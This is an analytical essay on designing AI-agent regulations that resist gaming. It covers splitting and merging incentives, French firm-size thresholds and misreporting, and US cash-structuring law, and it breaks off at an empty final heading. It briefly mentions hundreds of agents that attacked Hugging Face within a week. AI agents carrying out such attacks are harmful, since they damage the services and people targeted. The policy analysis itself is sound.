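Combining a flat fee per company with an equal charge per agent removes the incentive to move agents between companies, but still rewards companies for merging. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) distinguishes moving claims between existing parties from changing the number of parties. Suppose each company pays $10,000 plus $500 per agent. Moving twenty agents from one registered company to another leaves the total unchanged, but closing one of the companies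 saves $10,000.

Ju and colleagues also apply their result to income tax. If people could freely move income among themselves on paper, and the government redistributed all the tax it collected, only a flat tax rate with fixed payments to each person would give them no reason to move it. Most governments still tax high incomes at higher rates, which they can do because a person is hard to divide and the law restricts how freely people can assign their salaries to others. A rule for agents would have to create such restrictions before it could safely use a similar schedule.

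### When the unit itself can change

The equal charge is neutral only while the number of agents stays at 120. If the company has each agent do ten jobs in turn, it needs only twelve agents. Its bill falls from $60,000 to $6,000, and it also drops below the 50-agent threshold under the other rules without creating any new companies.

Such a rearrangement does not necessarily make the work worse. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. In one system, three agents solved school mathematics problems by breaking them down, doing the calculations and checking the answers. Li replaced them with a single agent that had instructions for all three steps and carried them out in one response. It was 92% accurate, compared with 94% for the three agents. In another test, one agent replaced four in answering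 questions that required several facts, and accuracy rose from 84% to 88%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, study groups of agents that run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. They prove that, under three conditions, a single agent that follows each set of instructions in turn and keeps the whole history in one conversation would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The tools must always give the same result for the same input, the choice of which role acts next must depend only on the visible history, and any randomness in the model's output must be the same in both cases.

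Some groups of agents cannot be replaced in this way. Li excludes agents that debate one another, hold private information, run on different models or make independent attempts at the same task. A single agent can also be too slow, because ten separate one-hour jobs take it ten hours. That delay would matter to a telephone help desk, but not to a company that needs its invoices checked by the end of the week.

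Tax categories create a similar problem. Pakistan taxed people at the higher rates for the self-employed once more than half their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found an unusually large number of people just below half. Companies can also design goods to fall on the lower-taxed side of a line between categories, which *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2015) calls tax-driven product innovation. The taxpayer doesn't have to split anything in either case. A tax on "agents" would likewise encourage companies to build systems that do the same work with fewer things that count as agents.

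### Quantities that survive division

A rule therefore needs a quantity that stays roughly the same however a company divides its work. If the company splits a piece of work in two, the measurements of the parts should add up to the measurement of the whole. A charge at the same rate per unit of that quantity would then not depend on how many parties or agents did the work. The measurements don't have to add up exactly, as long as rearranging the work costs the company more than it saves.

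Revenue meets the requirement when a company divides its customers between two businesses, because their revenues add up to the original amount. But if one business sells to the other, that sale is counted on top of the sale to the customer. Suppose a company sells an AI service to customers for $100. If it splits into one business that supplies the agents for $80 and another that sells the finished service for $100, their combined revenue is $180. Counting revenue can therefore reward merging, which would bring the total back to $100.

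Profit would avoid the double counting, but companies can hide profit more easily than turnover. In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) estimated that taxing Pakistani companies on turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income, although turnover taxes make production less efficient. A bigger weakness of both measures for AI rules is that agents can do a great deal without earning anything. A count of sales would have missed nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on an unreleased model.

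Counting actions works better here, since the count doesn't depend on whether anyone pays. If one instance instead of six did all the wholesaler's invoice checks, it would still open the same invoices and send the same emails. It might open the price list once instead of six times, but most of the 340 actions would remain. However, a company can split or merge actions as well as agents. An agent that sends fifty emails one at a time performs fifty actions, but if it writes a program that sends them all, a log may show only one.

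Compute is harder to avoid altogether. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need it whatever their goals are. Dividing work among agents that use the same model also doesn't reduce compute, because each agent has to process any material they share, as Xu and colleagues show. So a company can't get below a compute threshold by splitting work among more instances if the rule adds up their compute.

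Combining agents reduces compute. In Li's tests, replacing three or four agents with one cut the amount of text processed, a rough guide to compute, by 46–58%. A charge on compute would therefore reward merging somewhat, but the company would actually be using less computing power, which it already has a financial reason to do. Compute changes less than money or actions when a system is split. It still depends on the choice of model, since a smaller model may do the same job with much less.

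### Exemptions for small fleets

The drawback of an equal charge per agent is that it applies to everyone. At $500 per agent, the wholesaler would owe $3,000 a year for its six instances, and a student experimenting with five would owe $2,500. Some duties, such as commissioning an audit, also can't be divided into per-agent shares.

Even an equal charge per agent favors merging when each party also has fixed costs. If preparing a return costs each party $2,000, the company with 120 agents pays $62,000 as one party and $66,000 as three. The difference is small and discourages splitting, but the fixed cost falls most heavily on small companies that have nothing to merge with.

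There are good arguments for keeping some notches. In a discussion of economist Joel Slemrod's paper on notches, Shaviro (2010) suggested that they may make sense when continuous measurement is expensive or impossible. The 5,000-agent gap between McKinsey's two statements makes no difference under a threshold of 50, but an annual charge of $500 per agent would turn it into a difference of $2.5 million a year.

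Blinder and Rosen, in *Notches*, argue that notches deserve their bad reputation in welfare programmes, where someone can lose a whole benefit by earning a little more. But they think governments should seriously consider notches elsewhere, when they want to encourage or discourage some activity. For example, a government might fear 120 coordinated agents more than three isolated groups of 40. A threshold would serve its purpose if it led a company to separate its agents so thoroughly that the groups could no longer work together, but not if the company changed only the names on the registration forms.

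Regulators can keep exemptions if they add the parts together before applying the threshold. Three companies with 40 agents each would then count as 120 if one controller could direct them all, and the owner would pay for the audit. Three such companies would stay exempt if they were independent, as would the wholesaler. Because C is applied to the controller's total, dividing that total among subsidiaries doesn't change the cost, whatever the shape of C. De Frutos similarly argues that, in bankruptcy, requiring proportional shares is too demanding where one kind of manipulation isn't possible.

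Adding up a controller's agents does not remove the notch, so a company with 49 agents would still hesitate to start another. A controller could also still give the work of 120 agents to twelve, and only those twelve would be counted. An exemption can withstand both splitting and redrawn boundaries between agents only if it applies to the controller's total of something like compute, which changes less than the number of agents when the work is rearranged.

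## Firm-size thresholds: what companies do near the line

No country has yet tried a threshold for agents, but economists have long studied thresholds for employees. The best-known case is France, where many duties began when a firm reached 50 employees. French tax returns show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, and several economists have used that pattern to estimate what the duties cost the economy. Later research found that many firms reporting 49 employees had more.

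### How French law counted to 50

*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes the duties that applied at 50 employees, which changed little from 2000 to 2015. A firm had to organise elections for a works council, a body of employees that management had to inform before many decisions. It had to give the council a room, a budget of 0.2% of payroll and paid time for its members. It also had to set up a health and safety committee and, if its return on equity was above 5%, share profits with its staff. To dismiss ten or more people within 30 days for economic reasons, it had to propose a plan for saving their jobs or helping them find new ones.

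Under the labour code, employers counted full-time equivalents. A full-time permanent employee counted as one. For part-time staff, the employer added up the hours in their contracts and divided by the hours of a full-time job. Fixed-term and agency workers counted in proportion to the time they had been present over the previous twelve months, unless they were replacing someone absent. Apprentices did not count.

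Suppose a furniture maker has 44 full-time permanent employees, six who work half-time, four on contracts from January to June, and two apprentices. 56 people work there during the year, but the legal count in December is 44 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 49.

A firm also had to have at least 50 employees for several months before the duties began. A works council became compulsory once the monthly count had reached 50 in any twelve months of the previous three years, and the firm then had a year to hold the election. Profit-sharing became compulsory once the count had reached 50 in six months of one financial year.

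Firms reported a different number on their tax returns, the average of their headcounts on the last day of each quarter. Part-time staff counted as whole people, and agency workers were left out. The furniture maker would report 54. Most research on the threshold uses this number, although the labour code's main duties depended on the other count.

In 2019 the PACTE law made it harder to cross a threshold upwards. According to Option Finance's *Décryptage des mesures sociales de la loi Pacte* (2019), a rise now counts only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years, while a fall counts after one. The law also moved several duties from 20 employees to 50, including the requirement for written workplace rules. Ucanss' *Harmonisation des seuils sociaux instituée par la Loi Pacte* (2019), a technical note for social-security employers, adds that the law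 extended a single method of counting to more duties and regrouped the thresholds at three levels.

The five-year rule spares firms that grow briefly, but it is easy to exploit. A firm could employ 60 people for four years, drop to 49 in the fifth and repeat the cycle. It would be above the threshold in four years out of every five without ever taking on the duties the rule covers.

### The spike at 49

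Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) made the most influential estimate of the cost in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, which they revised until 2016. They used French firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrated on manufacturing. In an earlier version (Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen, 2013), they counted 416 manufacturing firms with 49 employees, just below the threshold, and 160 with 50.

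Their model starts from differences in managers' ability. A manager of ability α who hires n workers produces αf(n), where f rises more and more slowly because one person can supervise only so much. If the wage is w, the firm's profit is

αf(n) − wn with up to 49 workers, and

αf(n) − τwn − F with 50 or more.

Here τ raises the cost of every worker and F is a fixed cost. The most able managers run firms so large that they accept both costs, and the least able would not have reached 50 workers anyway. Managers in between, who would otherwise have hired, say, 53 people, stop at 49.

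Garicano and colleagues used a power law to estimate the costs. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size in a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the French duties had only a fixed cost, it would barely affect very large firms, and the line would return to its old position for firms well above 50 workers. In the tax returns the line stays lower, so Garicano and colleagues concluded that most of the cost grows with the number of workers.

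They put that cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on wages. Under their main assumptions, such a tax leaves about 9% fewer firms at each size well above the threshold than the pattern among small firms would predict. The 2.3% estimate depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows, and other values for this from the literature give estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%.

The loss to the whole economy also depends on how far wages can fall. If they can fall freely, workers bear much of the cost through lower pay, and the loss is 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of that is the cost of complying, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because workers are in the wrong firms. But France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so in the main estimate wages fall by only 70% of what they would in a fully flexible market. About 140,000 jobs disappear, and the loss is 3.4% of GDP. Small firms gain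 because they pay lower wages and don't have the duties.

In *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2014) reached a much lower figure from similar data for 1994–2000. They suspected that much of the burden comes only once, when a manager first learns the rules and sets up the committees. To check, they looked separately at firms that had previously had more than 55 employees. Among all firms, those with 49 employees outnumbered those with 50 by 2.4 to 1, but among these firms the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. They estimated a one-time cost of about a year's average salary and a continuing payroll tax of 0.04%.

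| Estimate | Cost to the firm | National loss if wages can fall | National loss if they cannot fall fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues, 2013 version | 1.3% of labour costs | Under 1% of GDP | 4–5% of GDP in the text, over 5% in the abstract |
| Garicano and colleagues, 2016 revision | 2.3% of labour costs | 1.3% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Gourio and Roys | A year's salary once, then 0.04% of payroll | 0.27% of output, or 0.02–0.03% if the number of firms can change | Not estimated |

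The 2013 version assumed that wages could not fall, whereas the revision let them fall partway. Gourio and Roys showed how much that assumption mattered. In the 2013 model, a 1% rise in labour costs cuts employment by 5%, so a 1.3% tax on the 70% of workers in larger firms removes about 4.5% of jobs, even if no firm stops growing at 49 workers. Gourio and Roys also argued that researchers who fit the whole range of firm sizes can mistake other departures from the power law for effects of the regulation.

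Garicano and colleagues replied that a one-time cost can't be the whole explanation, because firms that had already reached 50 employees within the past five years were still unusually likely to stay at 49. Both findings can be true if a firm pays most of the cost once and a little every year. But the size of the yearly cost determines whether the loss is 3.4% of GDP or too small to notice.

### What the payroll records show

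A firm near a threshold can stay small, report fewer employees than it has, or divide into several legal entities. Any of these could put it at 49 employees in the tax returns, but the firm gives up growth only if it stays small.

Askenazy and colleagues recalculated each firm's size from social-security records for 2002 to 2015 to distinguish staying small from misreporting. Employers file these records, which list every employee's job dates, hours and pay, so that the authorities can calculate pensions and other benefits. The researchers calculated both the quarterly headcount required on the tax return and the number of full-time equivalents, and the spike at 49 disappeared in both measures.

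Most firms' tax returns did not match the records even far from the threshold, where they had little reason to lie. About half reported too few employees, perhaps because they forgot trainees or rounded down. Close to 50 employees, the share reporting too few rose to about 70%. These firms were especially likely to leave out just enough employees to report 49, so firms with 50 left out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on. The pattern was still visible among firms that left out more than 20.

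Random errors in the rebuilt figures could also have hidden a real spike by spreading it over neighbouring sizes, but the researchers' results don't fit that explanation. If the tax returns were right, such errors would make some firms with 49 employees appear in the rebuilt figures with 50 and others with 48. Some firms would then seem to have reported one employee too few, and others one too many. The researchers found a cluster of firms that seemed to report one too few, but no cluster that seemed to report one too many.

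Firms could misreport so freely because the headcount on their tax return seldom affected how much tax they owed. One local tax used a related headcount from 2010, but the fine was only €200 for each worker left out. Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating could explain much, pointing to heavy fines and to the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009. Askenazy and colleagues answer that labour and social-security inspectors concentrate on undeclared workers and aren't responsible for checking the headcount on the tax return. A firm could therefore declare every worker to social security and still write 49 on its tax return.

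The false number was useful because staff and unions could look it up in the accounts that firms filed with the commercial courts. Calculating the true legal count required the hours of every part-time employee, and only an auditor appointed by the works council was entitled to see all of that information on the employees' behalf. In a firm without a council, therefore, nobody on the staff side could prove that it needed one. Labour inspectors could have checked firms' size, but the researchers read thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no sign that they did.

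Firms' compliance also followed their declared size. The share with a works council, or at least an election for one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50, but did not jump when the rebuilt full-time-equivalent count reached 50. Even at about 70 full-time equivalents, more than half of firms had not reported an election. Profit-sharing showed the same pattern.

This doesn't quite prove that declaring 49 protected a firm. A firm that had already set up a council had no reason to hide its size, so it may have reported honestly because it had complied. Either way, actually reaching 50 made little difference.

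One court case shows how hard the law was to enforce. A firm paid no profit share for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. It later grew and accepted a works council, whose auditor rechecked the old figures in 2009. For November 2004, the council's auditor counted 50.31 employees and the employer's auditor counted 49.98. They also differed by less than one employee for two other months. France's highest civil court accepted the council's figures in June 2017, more than eleven years after the end of 2005.

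### Whether the cost estimates survive

A firm that declares 49 employees but really has 53 has not given up growth, so a model that treats the spike at 49 as lost growth will overstate the harm. Supporters of the PACTE law had cited work by Garicano and colleagues to justify relaxing the thresholds. IPP's policy brief on the research, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, urges caution about estimates that assume firms obey the law.

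Askenazy and colleagues also looked for direct signs of harm. Firms that declared 49 employees later grew about as much as those that declared slightly more than 50. Among firms that really had 50 to 54, those that hid it later grew no more slowly than those that didn't, and ten years later they were almost as likely to declare 50 or more. Many seem to have postponed the duties instead of avoiding them for good. The groups already differed, so the comparison can't show what misreporting caused.

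Profits fell at the threshold by about €1,100 per employee, or €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute most of this to works councils and profit-sharing, which they say cost €40,000 on average after allowing for firms that don't comply. Part of that sum looks wrong, because they put the council's budget at €29,000, when 0.2% of the payroll of 50 people earning about €29,000 each is €2,900. With that correction, the two duties account for about €30,000, leaving nearly half the fall unexplained. Profit-sharing, which makes up €20,000 of the total, goes to workers, so it is not a loss to the economy in the way that wasted time is.

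In defense of the higher estimates, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen point out in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that up to 18% of the hours in the social-security data are imputed (filled in by statisticians) and that agency workers are missing before 2018. These errors could hide a real break at 50. The objection is fair for the count of full-time equivalents, but the rebuilt quarterly headcount uses only the dates of each job, and it has no spike either.

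Aghion and colleagues' other arguments are stronger. Garicano and colleagues had found a break at 50 in a simple year-end headcount from the social-security data, though it was fainter than the one in the tax returns. Aghion and colleagues also note that their method compares firms well below the threshold with firms well above it, so it does not depend on which firms have exactly 49 employees. And they found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50. Misreporting alone would not obviously produce that fall, since it would move somewhat larger firms, which innovate more, into the group below the threshold.

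Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, treats part of the apparent distortion as evasion. This middle position fits the evidence best. Much of the spike comes from misreporting, but some firms probably limit their growth. Official wording has also become careful. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, an official evaluation of the PACTE law, wrote only that tax declarations "seem" to show many firms reluctant to reach 50 employees.

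Finland offers clearer evidence that a threshold can hold back real growth. Until 2009, firms with more than €50,500 of annual capital depreciation paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that level. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that the rule reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. Employment, capital and value added at the affected firms were about 10% lower. The researchers used data from before the rule was abolished to predict firm sizes without it, and the predictions closely matched the actual sizes afterward.

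The effect reaches so far because growth builds on itself. Suppose 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small. In the long run, half of all firms will be large. If a threshold deters one in five of the small firms that would have grown, only 8% cross each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8/(8 + 10), or 44%. There are also fewer very large firms, because some that would have reached that size never cross the threshold.

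### Dividing the firm

A business with 60 employees can avoid duties that start at 50 by splitting into two companies of 30. Garicano and colleagues looked for this in France and concluded that it could not explain most of the spike at 49 employees, because both independent firms and subsidiaries clustered there. But when they combined subsidiaries into business groups, the break at 50 became less pronounced, which suggests that some groups had split to stay below the threshold.

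The paper gives several reasons why more owners did not split their firms into smaller companies. Each new company needs its own accounts, the owner must show that the companies operate independently, and the business becomes harder to control. French courts have also applied a few of the duties to whole groups of companies.

Sales-tax thresholds are easier to avoid, because a business can divide its turnover without dividing its workforce. Almost every country with a value-added tax exempts firms below some level of sales from registering. Japan introduced such a tax in 1989, with easier treatment for small firms. Onji (2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax and found that they had begun to cluster just below the limit for that treatment. This was probably because larger businesses had incorporated some of their parts separately.

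Small Finnish firms cluster just below the registration threshold for value-added tax, which Harju and colleagues (2019) attributed mainly to the cost of the paperwork rather than the tax itself. A threshold for AI agents could therefore encourage avoidance even if crossing it only meant filing a form.

### From employees to instances

The three responses carry over to agents to different degrees. Staying small would be easier but would probably do less lasting harm. A company that stops at 49 instances can start thousands more the next day, while a French firm that turns down a large order to stay at 49 employees can't hire and train twenty people within a week if it changes its mind. The Finnish losses built up because firms began each year from a smaller base, and a company running agents would have little to rebuild. It might still lose the customers it turned away.

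For the same reason, the French methods of counting over time would work badly for AI agents. A headcount on the last day of each quarter is reasonable for employees, since few firms would dismiss people for one day, but a company could pause its agents on those four days and run 10,000 the rest of the year.

Requiring twelve months above the threshold would also exempt short bursts of activity, which may be the most dangerous kind. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so within a week. If a government applied the PACTE rule to agents in January 2027 and began counting then, no duty would start before 2032.

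Counting full-time equivalents is more useful because an employer can't change the total by splitting one full-time job between two half-time workers. Counting the hours that AI instances work would similarly prevent a company from changing its total by splitting the same work among more instances. But the French calculation relies on a standard working week, which agents don't have.

The French finding on misreporting applies most directly to AI agents, because misreporting depends on how a government collects the number, not on what the number measures. Firms reported a figure that nobody checked, and that figure determined their duties. The social-security records were better because other people relied on them. An employee left out of them may lose part of her pension, so she has a reason to complain. Nobody would have a similar reason to complain if a company left an AI instance off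 a return.

A regulator would therefore need a record that someone other than the company being counted has an interest in keeping accurate, such as the model supplier's bills. Activity logs could also help, although the company itself often holds them. The French case also suggests that a simple count is worth some loss of precision. The legal definition was so detailed that two auditors could disagree over a third of an employee, and in practice people used a cruder number because they could see it.

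France's experience with splitting is a poor guide to how companies will divide their AI agents. Fear of losing control discouraged French manufacturers' owners from dividing their staff, but a company can divide its agents without losing control. Japanese businesses dividing their turnover are probably a closer comparison.

### When agents replace employees

Companies' growing use of agents will also change the effect of existing headcount thresholds, even if no law ever counts agents. A firm with 45 employees and 200 agents counts as a firm of 45 under the French rules. McKinsey's 25,000 agents don't count toward its headcount under employment law.

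Firms near 50 employees were already finding substitutes for the next hire. Garicano and colleagues found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold and annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710. Aghion and colleagues report, in a research brief on their own paper, that the regulation biases innovation towards automation that replaces labour. None of this research covers AI agents, but the incentive is the same. An agent that does the fiftieth employee's job saves that person's salary and keeps the firm below the threshold.

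Headcount thresholds still suit some duties when AI agents replace employees. A works council represents employees, so a firm with fewer of them has less need of one. But when headcount is used to measure the scale of a business, it becomes misleading as agents take over the work. France's rule on outside auditors is less affected because it also counts sales and total assets, which need not fall when a firm replaces its staff. Adding agents to the headcount would be a poor alternative because someone would have to decide how many agents equal one employee.

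The redundancy rules are the most awkward case. Aghion and colleagues note that whether a plan was compulsory depended on the firm's total employment at the date of the redundancy. Suppose a firm with 58 employees replaces nine of them with agents in the spring, which is too few to require a plan. It now has 49 employees, so in the autumn it can dismiss twenty more without a plan.

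## Structuring: how cash-reporting law treats deliberate splitting

A French employer can legally stop hiring at 49 people to avoid a works council, but an American who splits up cash deposits to keep each one below $10,000 and avoid a bank report commits a federal crime, even if she earned the money lawfully and paid tax on it. The United States has punished this kind of splitting since 1986, long enough to learn whom such a law catches and what its drawbacks are.

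### The report and its threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The currency transaction report identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone that person was acting for. It goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), where police and tax investigators can search for it. Large cash deposits are legal, and many of the reports concern grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

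The threshold is still $10,000 in December 2026, despite considerable pressure to raise it. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which a House committee approved in March 2026, would raise the cash-reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (Senator Kennedy's office, 2025) describes a Senate bill with the same figure. Neither bill is law. The Treasury could also raise the threshold without Congress. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that it might,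 although it had left the change out of a related rule proposal. By September, the Treasury secretary was talking about higher thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

For some businesses near the Mexican border, the reporting threshold has fallen instead. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that required certain money services businesses to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 from 7 March to 2 September 2026. Blankenship (2026) reported on 8 September, in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, that the same duty applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

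### Three deposits of $9,000

To deal with splitting, US law adds some transactions together, makes deliberate splitting a crime, and requires banks to report customers they suspect of it. Suppose a caterer has $27,000 in cash and makes three deposits of $9,000.

The rule for adding transactions together dates from 1987. FinCEN's regulations require a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, so if the caterer visits three branches on Tuesday, the bank must report $27,000. The same applies if she sends two employees with part of the money, provided the bank knows they are acting for her. Night and weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so $9,000 on Friday night, $9,000 on Saturday and $9,000 on Monday morning count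 as $27,000 deposited on Monday.

The rule does not cover the caterer if she uses three different banks on Tuesday, or one bank on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but the criminal law does. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, or to attempt or help to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

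The definition of structuring is very broad, and only purpose separates the crime from ordinary banking. In FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, the definition covers a person acting alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner".

| How the caterer pays in $27,000 | Currency report | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| One deposit | Yes | No |
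| Three branches of one bank on one day, because she has three stalls | Yes, if the bank knows all the money is hers | No |
| Three branches of one bank on one day, to avoid a report | Yes, if the bank knows all the money is hers | Yes, as an attempt if the bank reports anyway |
| Three banks on one day, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| One bank on three days, as her takings come in | No | No |
| One bank on three days, to avoid a report | No | Yes |

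The bank must also file a suspicious activity report if transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is structuring. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a letter to a financial institution, explains that deposits on different days don't have to be added together for a currency report but can still be structuring. A bank therefore has to watch for patterns over several days that its daily totals won't reveal.

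But the bank can't see the difference between the last two rows of the table. The examiners' manual tells banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, but to look into the customer's account history. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators went further, telling banks that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough to require a suspicious activity report without some reason to think the customer meant to avoid a currency report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that a Treasury under secretary had called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

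### How prosecutors prove purpose

FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes the owner of an East Coast limousine business. Over five months in 2007, he made about fifteen cash deposits totalling roughly $140,000, and all but two were between $9,000 and $9,900. Once, he gave a teller two stacks of $10,000, one for his own account and one for the business. When the teller began to fill in a currency report, the owner took $100 off each stack.

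This could not have worked, because the two stacks still came to $19,800 and the same man was depositing both. He eventually paid in only $9,900. But the attempt was strong evidence, because nothing had changed between the two versions of the deposit except that he had learned a report was coming. In 2009 a federal judge convicted him on one count of structuring and acquitted him on another. Prosecutors never alleged that the money came from crime.

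In 1987, Casey Lee Paul, a Florida plasterer trying to hide assets from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), exchanged a $74,500 cashier's check for eight smaller ones, six of them for $9,800 each. He turned those six into cash or gold over several days. When a thief stole his van with the proceeds inside, Paul called the police and made the prosecution's job even easier by telling a detective that he had used different days to stay below the $10,000 limit.

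On appeal, Paul argued that structuring had to happen within a single day, because banks only add up transactions made on the same day. Judge Eschbach rejected this in 1994, writing that whether the bank had to file a report was "wholly irrelevant" to whether the customer had structured. Under Paul's reading, the offence would have covered little beyond the transactions banks already add together.

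### What the accused must know

Someone might split a deposit knowing that the bank has to report large sums and that smaller sums will avoid the report, but not knowing that avoiding it this way is a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide whether such a person could be convicted.

Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. After learning that banks had to report too, he bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

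The penalty at that time applied to people who broke the law "willfully". The Court held, by five votes to four, that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, and it overturned his conviction. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people may have harmless reasons for avoiding a report, such as fearing that a record of a large deposit would attract burglars or wanting to hide money from a former spouse.

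Eight months later, Congress gave the structuring section its own penalty clause, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and leaves out the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the accused knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to avoid the report. They no longer have to prove that the accused knew structuring was a crime, so the depositor who fears burglars would now probably be guilty.

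There is a reasonable case for the change, because very few people know that structuring is an offence, and so the *Ratzlaf* rule protected nearly everyone who had not already consulted a lawyer. But the new rule depends on people realising that they can go to prison for avoiding paperwork in a way that seems lawful.

### Seizures from people with lawful money

The government could take the money without a conviction. Under civil forfeiture, it could bring a case against the funds themselves, and the owner then had to fight to get them back. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that the IRS had taken almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her it would save the bank paperwork. In 2013, the government seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a grocer in Michigan. His insurance covered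 cash losses only up to $10,000, so he had a reason to deposit his takings before they reached that amount. Both eventually recovered their money.

Hinders did mean to avoid the reports but thought this was helpful, and the law had no exception for that. Dehko had another reason for choosing a figure almost the same as the legal threshold, and investigators mistook the coincidence for evidence that he meant to avoid the reports.

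In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reviewed a sample of 278 structuring investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It found that about 91% concerned money from lawful sources. The government kept $17.1 million in those cases. Investigators usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money, and the Inspector General found little sign that they had considered reasonable explanations. Lawful businesses were probably attractive targets because, unlike many drug dealers, they bank their money openly.

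In 2014, the IRS announced that it would generally stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. The IRS must try to notify all the owners within 30 days. If an owner then asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a court holds one within 30 days and finds probable cause for the seizure.

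The 2019 Act restricts seizures, not prosecutions. A prosecutor could still charge someone like the limousine owner, with no suggestion of any other crime.

### Reports that few people open

Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main search system by the end of that period. The share they used is uncertain because some agencies copy the reports into their own systems, investigators can read a summary without opening the report, and a report that was opened may not have been used.

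The agencies nevertheless value currency reports. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% had used them in the previous three years, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and most of those said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

The IRS (2026) defends the current threshold with data from its criminal investigations. About two-thirds of those opened in fiscal 2025 had a currency report on the main suspect, and in 89% of that group, at least one report came from adding up smaller transactions. The median amounts were between $12,000 and $12,543, which suggests that a $30,000 threshold would remove a large share of these reports. However, the IRS does not show how many of the investigations would have failed without them, and some suspects, such as one who runs a restaurant, would have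 currency reports on file in any case.

Supporters also argue that currency reports work by making criminals behave suspiciously. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the threshold and try to stay below it, which leads banks to report them for structuring. Banks and other businesses reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023. This is a real benefit, but it makes the system's value hard to test, because both a currency report and its absence can count as a success. Anthony (2026), in testimony to Congress for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that agencies had still not delivered the statistics a 2020 law requires on the use of these reports.

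Adding transactions together causes problems. Some banks told GAO that they record who is carrying the cash for transactions of $500 or more, in case that person returns later in the day, while three large banks don't do so below $10,000. One bank had seen reports naming more than 750 people or businesses. Investigators said that such reports can combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money hard to trace.

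### Applying the same rules to agents

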